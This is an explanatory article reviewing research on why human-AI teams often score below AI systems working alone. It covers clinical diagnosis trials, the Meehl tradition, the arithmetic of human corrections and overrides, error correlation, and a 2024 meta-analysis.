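# Studies where AI alone outperforms human-AI teams

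## What the studies compare, and why teams were expected to win

Studies of human-AI teams compare how well people do a task with advice from an AI system with how well the people and the system each do it alone. Most of the tasks are judgments that someone can later check, such as what disease a patient has or whether a scan shows a tumor. In a large share of the studies, the team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. This is awkward for hospitals, courts and companies, which mostly use AI as an adviser and leave the decision to a person.

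In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases about real patients. Physicians with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, had a median score of 74%. Those who could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had 76%, and GPT-4 without a physician had 92%. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose each one, sensible next tests, and the final diagnosis, so the scores are not percentages of cases diagnosed correctly.

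### Three conditions, two standards

These studies generally compare the same three conditions. In the "human alone" condition, people can usually still use other tools. The physicians in that group, for example, could look up anything they liked but could not use a language model. In the human-AI team, a person and an AI system produce one answer together, usually with the AI advising and the person deciding. In the "AI alone" condition, graders mark the system's unedited answer, but people still do a good deal of the work beforehand. Clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts of each case, and the researchers had refined the wording of the prompt.

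The better partner is whichever scores higher alone, the human or the AI. If the team is meant to improve accuracy, it has to beat that score.

A team that beats the human alone achieves augmentation. A team that beats both the human alone and the AI alone achieves complementarity, which some papers call synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write this second standard as an inequality. Let L be the error that each party makes over a set of cases. The team reaches complementarity when

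L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

Augmentation requires only that the team do better than the human alone, or L(team) < L(human). When the AI is the better partner, a team can meet this standard and still do worse than the AI alone. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians scored 74 without GPT-4 and 76 with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The two-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of 50 physicians, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a modest real benefit remains possible.

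So "AI improves doctors' performance" can be true even when the AI would have done better without the doctor. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person can simply accept all of its advice. In that case, it is hard to say why the person is needed, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

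Studies need to test the AI alone to detect whether a physician's review makes its answers worse, but not everyone accepts that this condition belongs in the comparison. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a May 2026 paper on the design of medical AI research, the relevant question for practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. The paper's reasons are that regulators require human oversight and that clinicians use these systems as decision support, which is a fair description of current practice.

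A study that tests humans alone, AI alone, and the two together may still not show whether the team outperforms the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from September 2026, compared physicians with and without an AI assistant and also scored the AI by itself. The assisted physicians' odds of success were 1.24 times the AI's, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so either the team or the AI alone could have been better.

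Complementarity has limits as a goal. Ferrario and colleagues note that a very inaccurate human and a very inaccurate AI can achieve it by being slightly more accurate together. It is also a yes-or-no measure, so a tiny gain that took twice the time counts the same as a large gain that took little extra time. And nobody can check it until the correct answers are known, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to trust the AI about a current patient.

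### Accuracy and its parts

What counts as "better" also depends on the measure. Suppose 1,000 people have a screening scan and 100 of them have cancer. The results below are invented.

| | Cancers found (of 100) | False positives (of 900 healthy) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70 | 90 | 70% | 90% | 88% |
| AI alone | 85 | 45 | 85% | 95% | 94% |
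| Human-AI team | 88 | 81 | 88% | 91% | 90.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the reader clears. A false positive is a healthy person whom the reader flags. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 calls that are right. The human alone finds 70 cancers and clears 810 healthy people, so 880 of the 1,000 calls are right.

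Accuracy can be very misleading when a disease is rare. A reader who called all these scans healthy would be 90% accurate, better than the human in the table, but would miss every cancer.

The team here beats the human on every measure. Compared with the AI, it is less accurate but more sensitive, finding three more cancers and raising 36 more false alarms. Whether that makes the team better than the AI depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary follow-up. A researcher who reported only sensitivity could call the team complementary, but even that would be a bit generous. Many scan-reading systems produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a scan counts as suspicious. With a lower cut-off, the AI might have found the same three cancers with fewer false alarms than the team, in which case the team's advantage would not come from the human.

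### Too much trust and too little

People who receive advice from an AI can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means accepting the AI's answer when their own evidence should have led them to reject it. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves.

Both definitions depend on the information the person had, so the outcome of a single case is not enough to show that either applies. A radiologist who accepts the AI's wrong reading of a scan has not shown automation bias if no human could have read the scan better. A radiologist who overrules the AI because of an earlier scan that it never received may be acting sensibly, even if the AI turns out to be right.

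In the GPT-4 trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This gap does not establish that the physicians were averse to the AI's advice. They typed their own questions, whereas the 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had worked on, so the physicians may never have seen answers of that quality. The trial did not measure why the AI's lead disappeared when physicians used it, as *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes.

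### Where the optimism came from

Thomas Malone of MIT, who co-wrote a large statistical review of these experiments, called the poor performance of human-AI combinations "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. He added that many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better.

It was reasonable to expect human-AI teams to win. Groups of people can outperform their best member, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* traces the hope for human-AI teams partly to that finding. People and AI models also tend to make different kinds of errors, so in principle each could correct the other's. And a person who sees the AI's answer can always copy it, so the team should do at least as well as the AI alone. The analogy with groups is imperfect, though, because groups of people often gain by dividing the labor between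 members with different strengths, while in the typical AI-advice experiment the person and the AI judge the same case.

Human-AI teams had early successes. The 2022 survey *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* cited work on breast X-rays in which physicians and AI together made better diagnoses than either did alone. Chess was another favorite example, but by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken even the best human-computer teams, according to Medical Economics in August 2026.

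In 2009 Charles Friedman, a researcher in biomedical informatics (the study of how health care and medical science use information), proposed what he called the field's Fundamental Theorem, which holds that people do better with the help of an information resource than without it. The theorem is about augmentation. It compares a person who has help with the same person without it, and makes no claim about how the resource would perform alone. That omission hardly matters for many information resources, such as drug databases, which do not make diagnoses.

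Friedman also attached conditions. According to *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, one is that the resource must offer something the person does not already know. Another is that success depends on how the person and the resource interact, which nobody can predict.

Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, objected early to the word "theorem", arguing that the statement is an intuitive hypothesis that no one can deduce, demonstrate or falsify. They also wrote that it could be refuted in practice, which is hard to reconcile with their first objection. Both points may be partly right. Anyone can test the statement for a particular tool and a particular group of doctors, as Goh and colleagues in effect did, finding no clear gain. But a defender can always reply that the interaction went wrong in that case, and Friedman's conditions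 allow that reply.

A bolder version of Friedman's theorem later took hold, in which the combination also beats the computer alone. *The Co-Piloting Model for Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medicine* stated it as fact in November 2024, within weeks of the GPT-4 trial's publication. By May 2026 the bolder version was being presented as the theorem itself, as in *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* that conceded that recent results "fly in the face" of it. GPT-4's score of 92% when working alone contradicts only the bolder version. The problem for Friedman's original sentence is the other two scores, 74% and 76%.

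A month earlier, *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) had taken a different approach. It claims that people and AI working separately are both outperformed by a whole network of care, research and public health that learns as it goes and "continuously optimizes" how the two work together. Jonathan Chen was also an author of the GPT-4 trial, so he knew its results. The article is a viewpoint that reports no data, and its claim depends heavily on the phrase "continuously optimizes". A health system that was free to optimize could give a task to the AI wherever the AI did better alone, so it would rarely do worse than the AI. But that is a claim about how to run a health system, and it gives little reason to expect much from a doctor with a chatbot.

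### The clinician and the formula

Psychologists had been collecting less encouraging evidence since the 1950s. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota asked whether an expert who thinks over a set of facts about a person, such as test scores, life history and interviewers' ratings, predicts better than an equation that combines them by a fixed rule. Researchers call the expert's method clinical and the equation's method statistical or mechanical. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl reported that the statistical method had done as well or better in every one of the roughly 20 studies that existed in 1954. By 1996 there were 136 studies, and the statistical method had done as well or better in nearly all of them.

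The standard figures come from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Grove, Zald and colleagues. It covered predictions about human health and behavior and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in only 6% to 16%. In the remaining half or so, the two were about equally accurate, which in practice favors the mechanical method because it costs almost nothing to run.

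These comparisons between a person and a formula suggest which is likely to be the better partner, but they don't test what happens when the clinician sees the formula's answer and can change it. Meehl gave an example of that situation that people still argue over. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but any sensible person who learns that the professor has just broken a leg would disregard that prediction.

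The broken leg is the best case for human input for three reasons. The fact is not in doubt, its implication is close to certain, and the equation has no input for it because broken legs are too rare to be included among the predictors. A clinician's feeling that a patient is somehow different from the others usually lacks the first two of these features. In the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled, clinicians were free to make whatever exceptions they liked, and the equations still did better on average.

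Unlike Meehl's equation, a language model reads text, so if the broken leg is in the notes, the model has that information. The person then has an advantage only in what nobody wrote down, such as how ill the patient looks or what a relative mentioned. Trials with written cases remove even that advantage, since the physician and the AI work from the same text. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their cases left out patient interviewing and the clinical setting, where a doctor would be most likely to learn such unwritten facts.

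## When a weaker judge can improve on a stronger one

A person who is less accurate overall than an AI system can still improve its answers by correcting enough of its mistakes without making too many of its right answers wrong. How many corrections are enough depends on the AI's accuracy, and the exact condition can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### Reviewing right-or-wrong answers

Suppose an AI is right in a share A of cases, and a person reviews each answer and may change it. The correction rate, c, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person puts right. The false-override rate, f, is the share of the AI's right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The person therefore adds c(1 − A) to the AI's accuracy and takes away fA:

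team accuracy = A + c(1 − A) − fA

The person helps only if the first amount is larger than the second, which means

c/f > A/(1 − A)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, there are nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to fix, so the correction rate must be more than nine times the false-override rate. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times the false-override rate.

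If a reviewer corrects 30% of an AI's mistakes and spoils 5% of its right answers, the review raises accuracy only when the AI gives fewer than six right answers for each wrong one, which means it is less than about 86% accurate. With an AI that is 70% accurate, the reviewer fixes 9 answers in every 100 and spoils 3.5, so the team reaches 75.5%. With an AI that is 90% accurate, the reviewer fixes 3 and spoils 4.5, so the team falls to 88.5%.

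Both c and f may change as models improve, so this is not a forecast. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower c. People may also trust the AI more and overrule it less, which would lower both c and f.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this condition and applies it to seven clinical studies. Clinicians in these studies gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The rates below follow from the counts in the paper.

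| Task | Human alone | AI alone | c | f | c/f | A/(1 − A) | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88% |
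| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80% |

In the first four studies, the AI was better than the human, and the team did worse than the AI alone. In the last three, the human was better than the AI, though only slightly in the spinal X-ray study, and the team did better than either alone. Seven studies are too few to establish a general rule, and five of them used a simulated AI.

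The knee MRI study shows that good reviewers can still make results worse. The radiologists corrected two thirds of the AI's mistakes but also overruled a fifth of its right answers. Because the AI had four times as many right answers as mistakes, the radiologists introduced more errors than they fixed.

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their own counts seem to fit stubbornness better than deference. In those four studies, clinicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI kept their own answer about 85% to 91% of the time, compared with only 64% in the colorectal study, where the team won. The four losing teams were hurt because clinicians who started with a wrong answer often kept that too, in 59% to 84% of the cases where the AI was right. Asking people to commit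 to an answer first may encourage this stubbornness.

The AI's accuracy also limits how much any reviewer can add. If the final answer is always either the person's or the AI's, the gain over the AI can't exceed the share of cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. That share can't be larger than the AI's error rate, so even a perfect reviewer could add no more than two percentage points to an AI that is 98% accurate.

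Teams tend to perform well below the best they could achieve. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people judged the sentiment of texts or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It compared the real teams with an ideal team that uses the AI's answer whenever it is right and the unaided human's answer otherwise. The real teams beat both partners on all three tasks, but achieved only 38% and 36% of the possible gain on the two sentiment tasks and 21% on the LSAT. The reanalysis also found that the LSAT result might not hold for a new set of questions.

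A team can exceed the ceiling because people sometimes reconsider their answers. In the spinal X-ray study, clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 10 of the 14 readings where they and the AI were both initially wrong. They also abandoned the right diagnosis in 16 of the 177 readings where both were initially right.

### Averaging two estimates

Many judgments are numbers, such as how many days a patient will stay in the hospital, and two numbers can be averaged. Suppose neither the human nor the AI is biased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Let a be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the AI's errors, h that of the human's, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. If the human's estimate gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

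V = w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

The numerator of this fraction is positive only when r is less than a/h, the ratio of the AI's error spread to the human's. Once the correlation reaches that ratio, the human's judgment should get no weight. Giving it a little weight reduces the AI's share of the error but adds some of the human's, and at that correlation the two effects cancel out.

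Suppose the AI's errors have a spread of 1 day, the human's have a spread of 2 days, and the correlation is 0.2. The correlation is below the threshold of 1/2, so the human can help. The best weight on the human is 1/7, which cuts the variance from the AI's 1 to about 0.91. A plain average raises it to 1.45. Any weight on the human above 2/7 gives a worse result than the AI alone, so a much weaker judge can help only if its weight is small.

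Above the threshold, the best weight on the human's estimate becomes negative, so a formula should move its estimate away from the human's. This is mathematically sound, but a person with the final say is very unlikely to do it.

### Where the human's value comes from

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to think about the correlation between two judges' errors. Each judge averages several cues, all equally noisy readings of the truth. The errors are correlated because the judges share some cues.

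The hospital example fits an AI with 40 cues and a human with 10, 4 of which are shared. The human still gets a small weight because the other 6 are private information. If the AI's 40 cues included all 10 of the human's, the correlation would be exactly 1/2, the threshold at which the human's weight falls to zero, because in this model the human would have nothing to add.

Private information can greatly improve a decision even when it comes from a fairly unreliable judge. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is about 6.5%, too low to justify most treatments. If both flag it, and their errors are independent, the chance is about 83%. If the AI had looked at the same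 evidence in the same way as the doctor, its agreement would add almost nothing.

People often miss this distinction and treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation even when it relies on the same test results, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. It does little harm in the hospital example. Someone who weighted the two estimates as if they were independent would give the human's estimate a weight of 1/5 rather than 1/7, and the variance would be 0.93. But the harm grows if the AI acquires more cues and the human still has 10% of them. Once the AI has about 59 cues to the human's 10, weighting the estimates this way does worse than using the AI alone, even though the human still has about four cues that the AI lacks.

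Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone must eventually outperform human-AI teams if AI keeps improving and people keep making this mistake. The result depends on people not learning to avoid the mistake, because a person who perfectly combined their own judgment with the AI's would never do worse than the AI.

Even when two judges have the same information, they may make different errors because they process it differently. In trials with written cases, this difference is the main thing a physician can still contribute.

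### No Free Lunch

Choosing the best weights requires knowing how the two judges' errors are related, which usually means having past cases with known answers. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that without such data, the team cannot rely on following whichever judge is more confident, even if both are honest about their uncertainty.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Each judge gives a calibrated probability, which means, for example, that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which the judge assigns 80%. A collaboration rule turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no, and the same probabilities always produce the same answer. A rule is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *less* accurate judge in every possible setting, which is a very weak requirement. The theorem states that the only reliable rules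 are those that always follow the same judge, apart from an exception for complete certainty.

The proof shows how to build a setting in which any other rule fails. Here is a small version for the rule "follow whoever is more confident". Eleven patients may have a disease:

| Patients | Truth | Human's probability | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 80% |
| 1 | Ill | 33% | 100% |
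| 8 | Ill | 100% | 80% |

Both judges are calibrated. The human gives three patients a one-third probability of being ill, and one of them is. The AI gives ten patients an 80% probability, and eight of them are ill. Working alone, the human calls those three patients healthy and gets 10 of the 11 patients right. The AI calls everyone ill and gets 9 right. The rule also gets 9 right, because it follows the AI on the two healthy patients, where the AI's 80% is further from 50% than the human's 33%.

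If we add eleven more patients with the roles reversed, so that the human makes the AI's mistakes and the AI makes the human's, each judge is right about 19 of the 22 patients, but the rule is right about only 18. Averaging the two probabilities leads to the same four errors. Peng and colleagues show that this construction works in general. If a rule ever overrules a judge who isn't undecided, there is a setting where the rule is less accurate than that judge and no more accurate than the others. Mixing one such setting for each judge produces a setting where the rule is less accurate than every judge.

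Calibration, however, describes a judge's cases as a whole. An AI that says 80% may be right 80% of the time overall and still be wrong every time the human disagrees, as it is with the two healthy patients. Certainty is the exception, since a calibrated judge who says 100% is always right, whatever anyone else thinks. The only safe way to collaborate is therefore for one partner to make the decisions and the other to step in only when completely sure. Even 95% confidence is not enough for a guarantee. Meehl's broken leg is about as close to complete certainty as real cases get.

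The theorem guarantees that a rule will fail in some setting, but such settings may be rare or contrived. It also covers only rules that use nothing but the probabilities, whereas a doctor in a hospital also sees the patient. Peng and colleagues point out two ways around it. One is independence between the judges, which makes majority votes work, but nobody can simply assume that a person and an AI are independent. The other is to learn from past cases when each judge tends to be right.

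The result also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. With squared error, a simple average never does worse than the weaker judge. In the hospital example, the simple average had a variance of 1.45, worse than the AI's 1 but much better than the human's 4.

### Learning how the errors are related

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used the second approach in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They had 145 people sort blurred or distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same pictures.

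In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every category. The true category tends to score higher, but the scores are noisy, and the noise in the two judges' scores may be correlated. The model uses pictures with known answers to estimate how good each judge is, how stated confidence relates to the hidden scores, and how strongly the noise is correlated. For a new picture, it calculates the most probable category from both judges' answers and confidence.

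The correlation between a person and a program was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. The people and programs were given the same pictures, so this difference must come from how they process them.

Steyvers and colleagues say a human-AI pair shows "complementarity" only if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs. This is harder than the usual test of beating a single human and a single AI, because in their model a second opinion of the same kind also helps. Pairs passed only when the human and the AI were fairly close in accuracy. The allowable gap would have been wider, though still limited, if their errors had been completely uncorrelated. When the gap was small enough, an AI could be less accurate than a person and still be a better partner for that person than another human. Likewise, a less accurate person could be a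 better partner for an AI than a second AI.

The human-AI pair was more accurate when the model used both judges' confidence ratings and corrected for their typical mistakes than when it did neither. Accuracy was 93.3% versus 89.5% on the least distorted pictures, and 74.8% versus 63.6% on the most distorted.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the more ambitious claim that there is a critical error correlation above which no rule that uses only the judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. For two equally good judges who are right only slightly more than half the time, the critical value roughly equals their accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested the claim on 4,000 human-AI pairs built from the picture data. Pairs with error correlations below the critical value gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member,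 while pairs above it gained 0.3, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The data support the general idea that teams gain more when their members' errors are less correlated, but the exact bounds are hard to believe. The formula for the best possible team accuracy implies that two people flipping coins could reach 75% by combining their guesses. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, combining two equally accurate judges helps whenever their correlation is below 1, so the gain doesn't disappear at some lower correlation. Guo and colleagues assume much the same kind of normally distributed evidence, and they only sketch their proofs. It seems safer to conclude that high correlation shrinks the gain than that it rules out any gain.

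A third result covers the common situation in which people don't know how good the AI is at the task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who can see how often the AI agrees with them but has few true answers to check it against. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments but can't run them all. Byun and Wilder ask when this person is guaranteed augmentation, meaning that they do better with the AI's predictions than without them, though not necessarily better than the AI alone.

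If a person knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any new information in those predictions would help. Without that knowledge, improvement is easy to guarantee only if the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and the AI is known to have some minimum skill. If the errors are positively correlated, the person needs to be sure that the AI is good enough, and their own judgment has to be poor enough, to make up for the shared errors. The case for using the AI is then mostly that the human is weak, which Byun and Wilder describe as a movement toward automation.

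The correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. Even so, the guaranteed method of combining the forecasts barely improved on the statistically corrected human forecasts. On ForecastBench, it reduced the squared error from 0.154 to 0.153.

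### A formula that combines, or a person who decides

In most of these results, a formula combined judgments that people and AI had made separately. In the picture experiment, for example, people never saw the programs' answers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same model to language models and also combines the judgments statistically. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), combining human and AI ratings according to confidence was about 3% more accurate than using AI ratings alone.

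A doctor who decides after seeing the AI's advice differs from a formula in two ways, and both generally make the result worse. A formula can learn its weights from thousands of past cases, while the doctor has to guess how much weight the advice deserves. Once the doctor has seen the advice, their judgment is also no longer independent of it, so they may share the AI's errors.

There is some direct evidence of the second problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the change was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In the data that *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reanalyzed, people who had the AI's help did worse than people working alone on all 23 questions that the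 AI got wrong. A low correction rate can therefore mean that people had the right answer available and gave it up because of the advice.

Discussion has an advantage over averaging because people and AI systems that exchange information can reach an answer that neither proposed at the start, as Ferrario and colleagues note. In the hospital example, the best weighted average of the two estimates had a variance of 0.91. If the human and the AI could instead share all their cues and count each one once, they would have 46 between them, and the variance would fall to 0.87. To get that benefit, the doctor would have to give the AI the facts it lacks or find out which facts its advice already takes into account, and neither is possible if the doctor sees only the AI's final answer.

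## Meta-analyses of human-AI combinations

The best-known meta-analysis of human-AI teams is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It searched three research databases for experiments published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023. To qualify, an experiment had to measure the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the team, and report enough statistics to compare them. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They reported 106 experiments, which produced 370 comparisons because many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures of success.

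### The size of the gap

Some of the experiments measured accuracy, while others measured errors or the quality of a piece of work. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of scores among participants:

g = J × (team's mean − baseline's mean) / SD

SD is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the team averages 5 points less than the AI alone, g is about −0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are a poor guide to practical importance, since the same 5 points would give a g of −1 if the standard deviation were 5.

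The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean the team performed better. The last column comes from the supplement to *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the preprint of the same paper.

| Comparisons | Number | Team vs. better partner | Team vs. human alone | Team vs. AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
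| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | +0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | +2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) | +0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | +0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) | +1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) |

On average, human-AI teams did better than the human alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Across all 370 comparisons, teams did slightly better than the AI alone, though the interval includes zero. In the 249 comparisons where the AI was better than the human, teams did clearly worse than the AI alone.

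The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. Averaging −0.54 and +0.46, weighted by the number of comparisons behind each, gives about −0.21, close to the published result. If the AI had outperformed the human in only half of the comparisons, the same calculation would give about −0.04.

The human-AI team was more accurate than either the human or the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. Some of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

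### Fake hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate why relative skill matters with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong. Participants from the same pool used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and human-AI teams were 69% accurate, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate and teams were 90% accurate, nine points above people alone.

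Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Reaching 90% accuracy on the bird pictures did require good judgment. The AI got 27 of every 100 pictures wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes (63%), and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to overrule.

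This explanation is only a hypothesis, and the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, people and the AI may find different birds difficult, which would make their errors less correlated.

Who makes the final decision probably matters too. In more than 95% of the systems in the review, the AI gave its input and a person then decided. A person who is better than the AI can keep the team at their own level by ignoring the advice, but one who is worse can match the AI only by deferring to it, which many people are reluctant to do.

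Relative skill may also explain the difference between decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number, and creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended such as a text. That difference is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks is not, and it comes from only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks favor teams because they combine inspiration, which people can supply, with routine work that an AI can do. A simpler explanation is that the AI systems of the time may have been bad at creating things on their own, since teams beat the AI alone by much more on creation tasks than on decision tasks (last column of the table). The review tested each characteristic separately, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

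### Problems with the average

The results vary widely between comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation to something other than sampling error. Their estimates imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect of −0.23. The true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −2.4 to +1.9, so the average does little to predict how a particular team will perform.

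Knowing that the AI outperforms the human only helps somewhat in predicting how the team will perform, because the effects vary as widely in those experiments as they do overall. If the effects follow a bell curve, the team would still beat the AI in roughly a third of those cases, though a few extreme results may have inflated that estimate. The average effect is fairly stable, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single experiment or paper is left out.

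Comparing the team with the better partner also introduces a small bias against teams. The better partner is whichever scored higher in the experiment, and a high score is partly luck. Suppose the human, the AI and the team are all equally good, and each average score is as noisy as an average over 50 participants. The higher of the human and AI scores will tend to be slightly too high, so the team's g will average about −0.08 instead of zero.

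The bias is larger in smaller experiments, but it nearly disappears when one partner is better by half a standard deviation or more. It could explain part of the −0.23 but only a small part of the −0.54, and it suggests that the +0.46 is, if anything, too low. Researchers could avoid it by using half of their data to identify the better partner and the other half to measure the gap.

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, none of the four reviewers raises this bias. Reviewer 3 objected instead that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions to catch rare but very serious errors, which barely affect an average score. The reviewer also thought that researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well.

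In response, Vaccaro and colleagues added a passage recommending measures that account for how serious different errors are. The reviewer's criticism is fair, but it depends on people catching the AI's rare disasters, and an average score can't show whether they do.

Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favor studies in which the human-AI team beats the human alone, so the true benefit to people may be smaller than +0.64. They found no sign of selective publication in the comparison between the team and whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (−0.23).

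### Newer AI systems

The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. The search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and many of the systems were simple statistical models. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, researchers simulated the AI.

The average effect for teams compared with the better partner alone was −0.56 in studies from 2020 and −0.47 in those from 2021, but +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about human oversight of AI, notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction for 2022 and 2023. The trend could suggest that teamwork was improving, and Vaccaro and colleagues saw "potential signs of progress".

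Their other figures suggest a different explanation. Between 2020 and 2022, the advantage of teams over humans alone changed little, from 0.64 to 0.58, while their advantage over the AI alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82. The AI systems in the later experiments were apparently weaker relative to the people using them, which would raise the team's score against the better partner even if nobody had become better at using AI.

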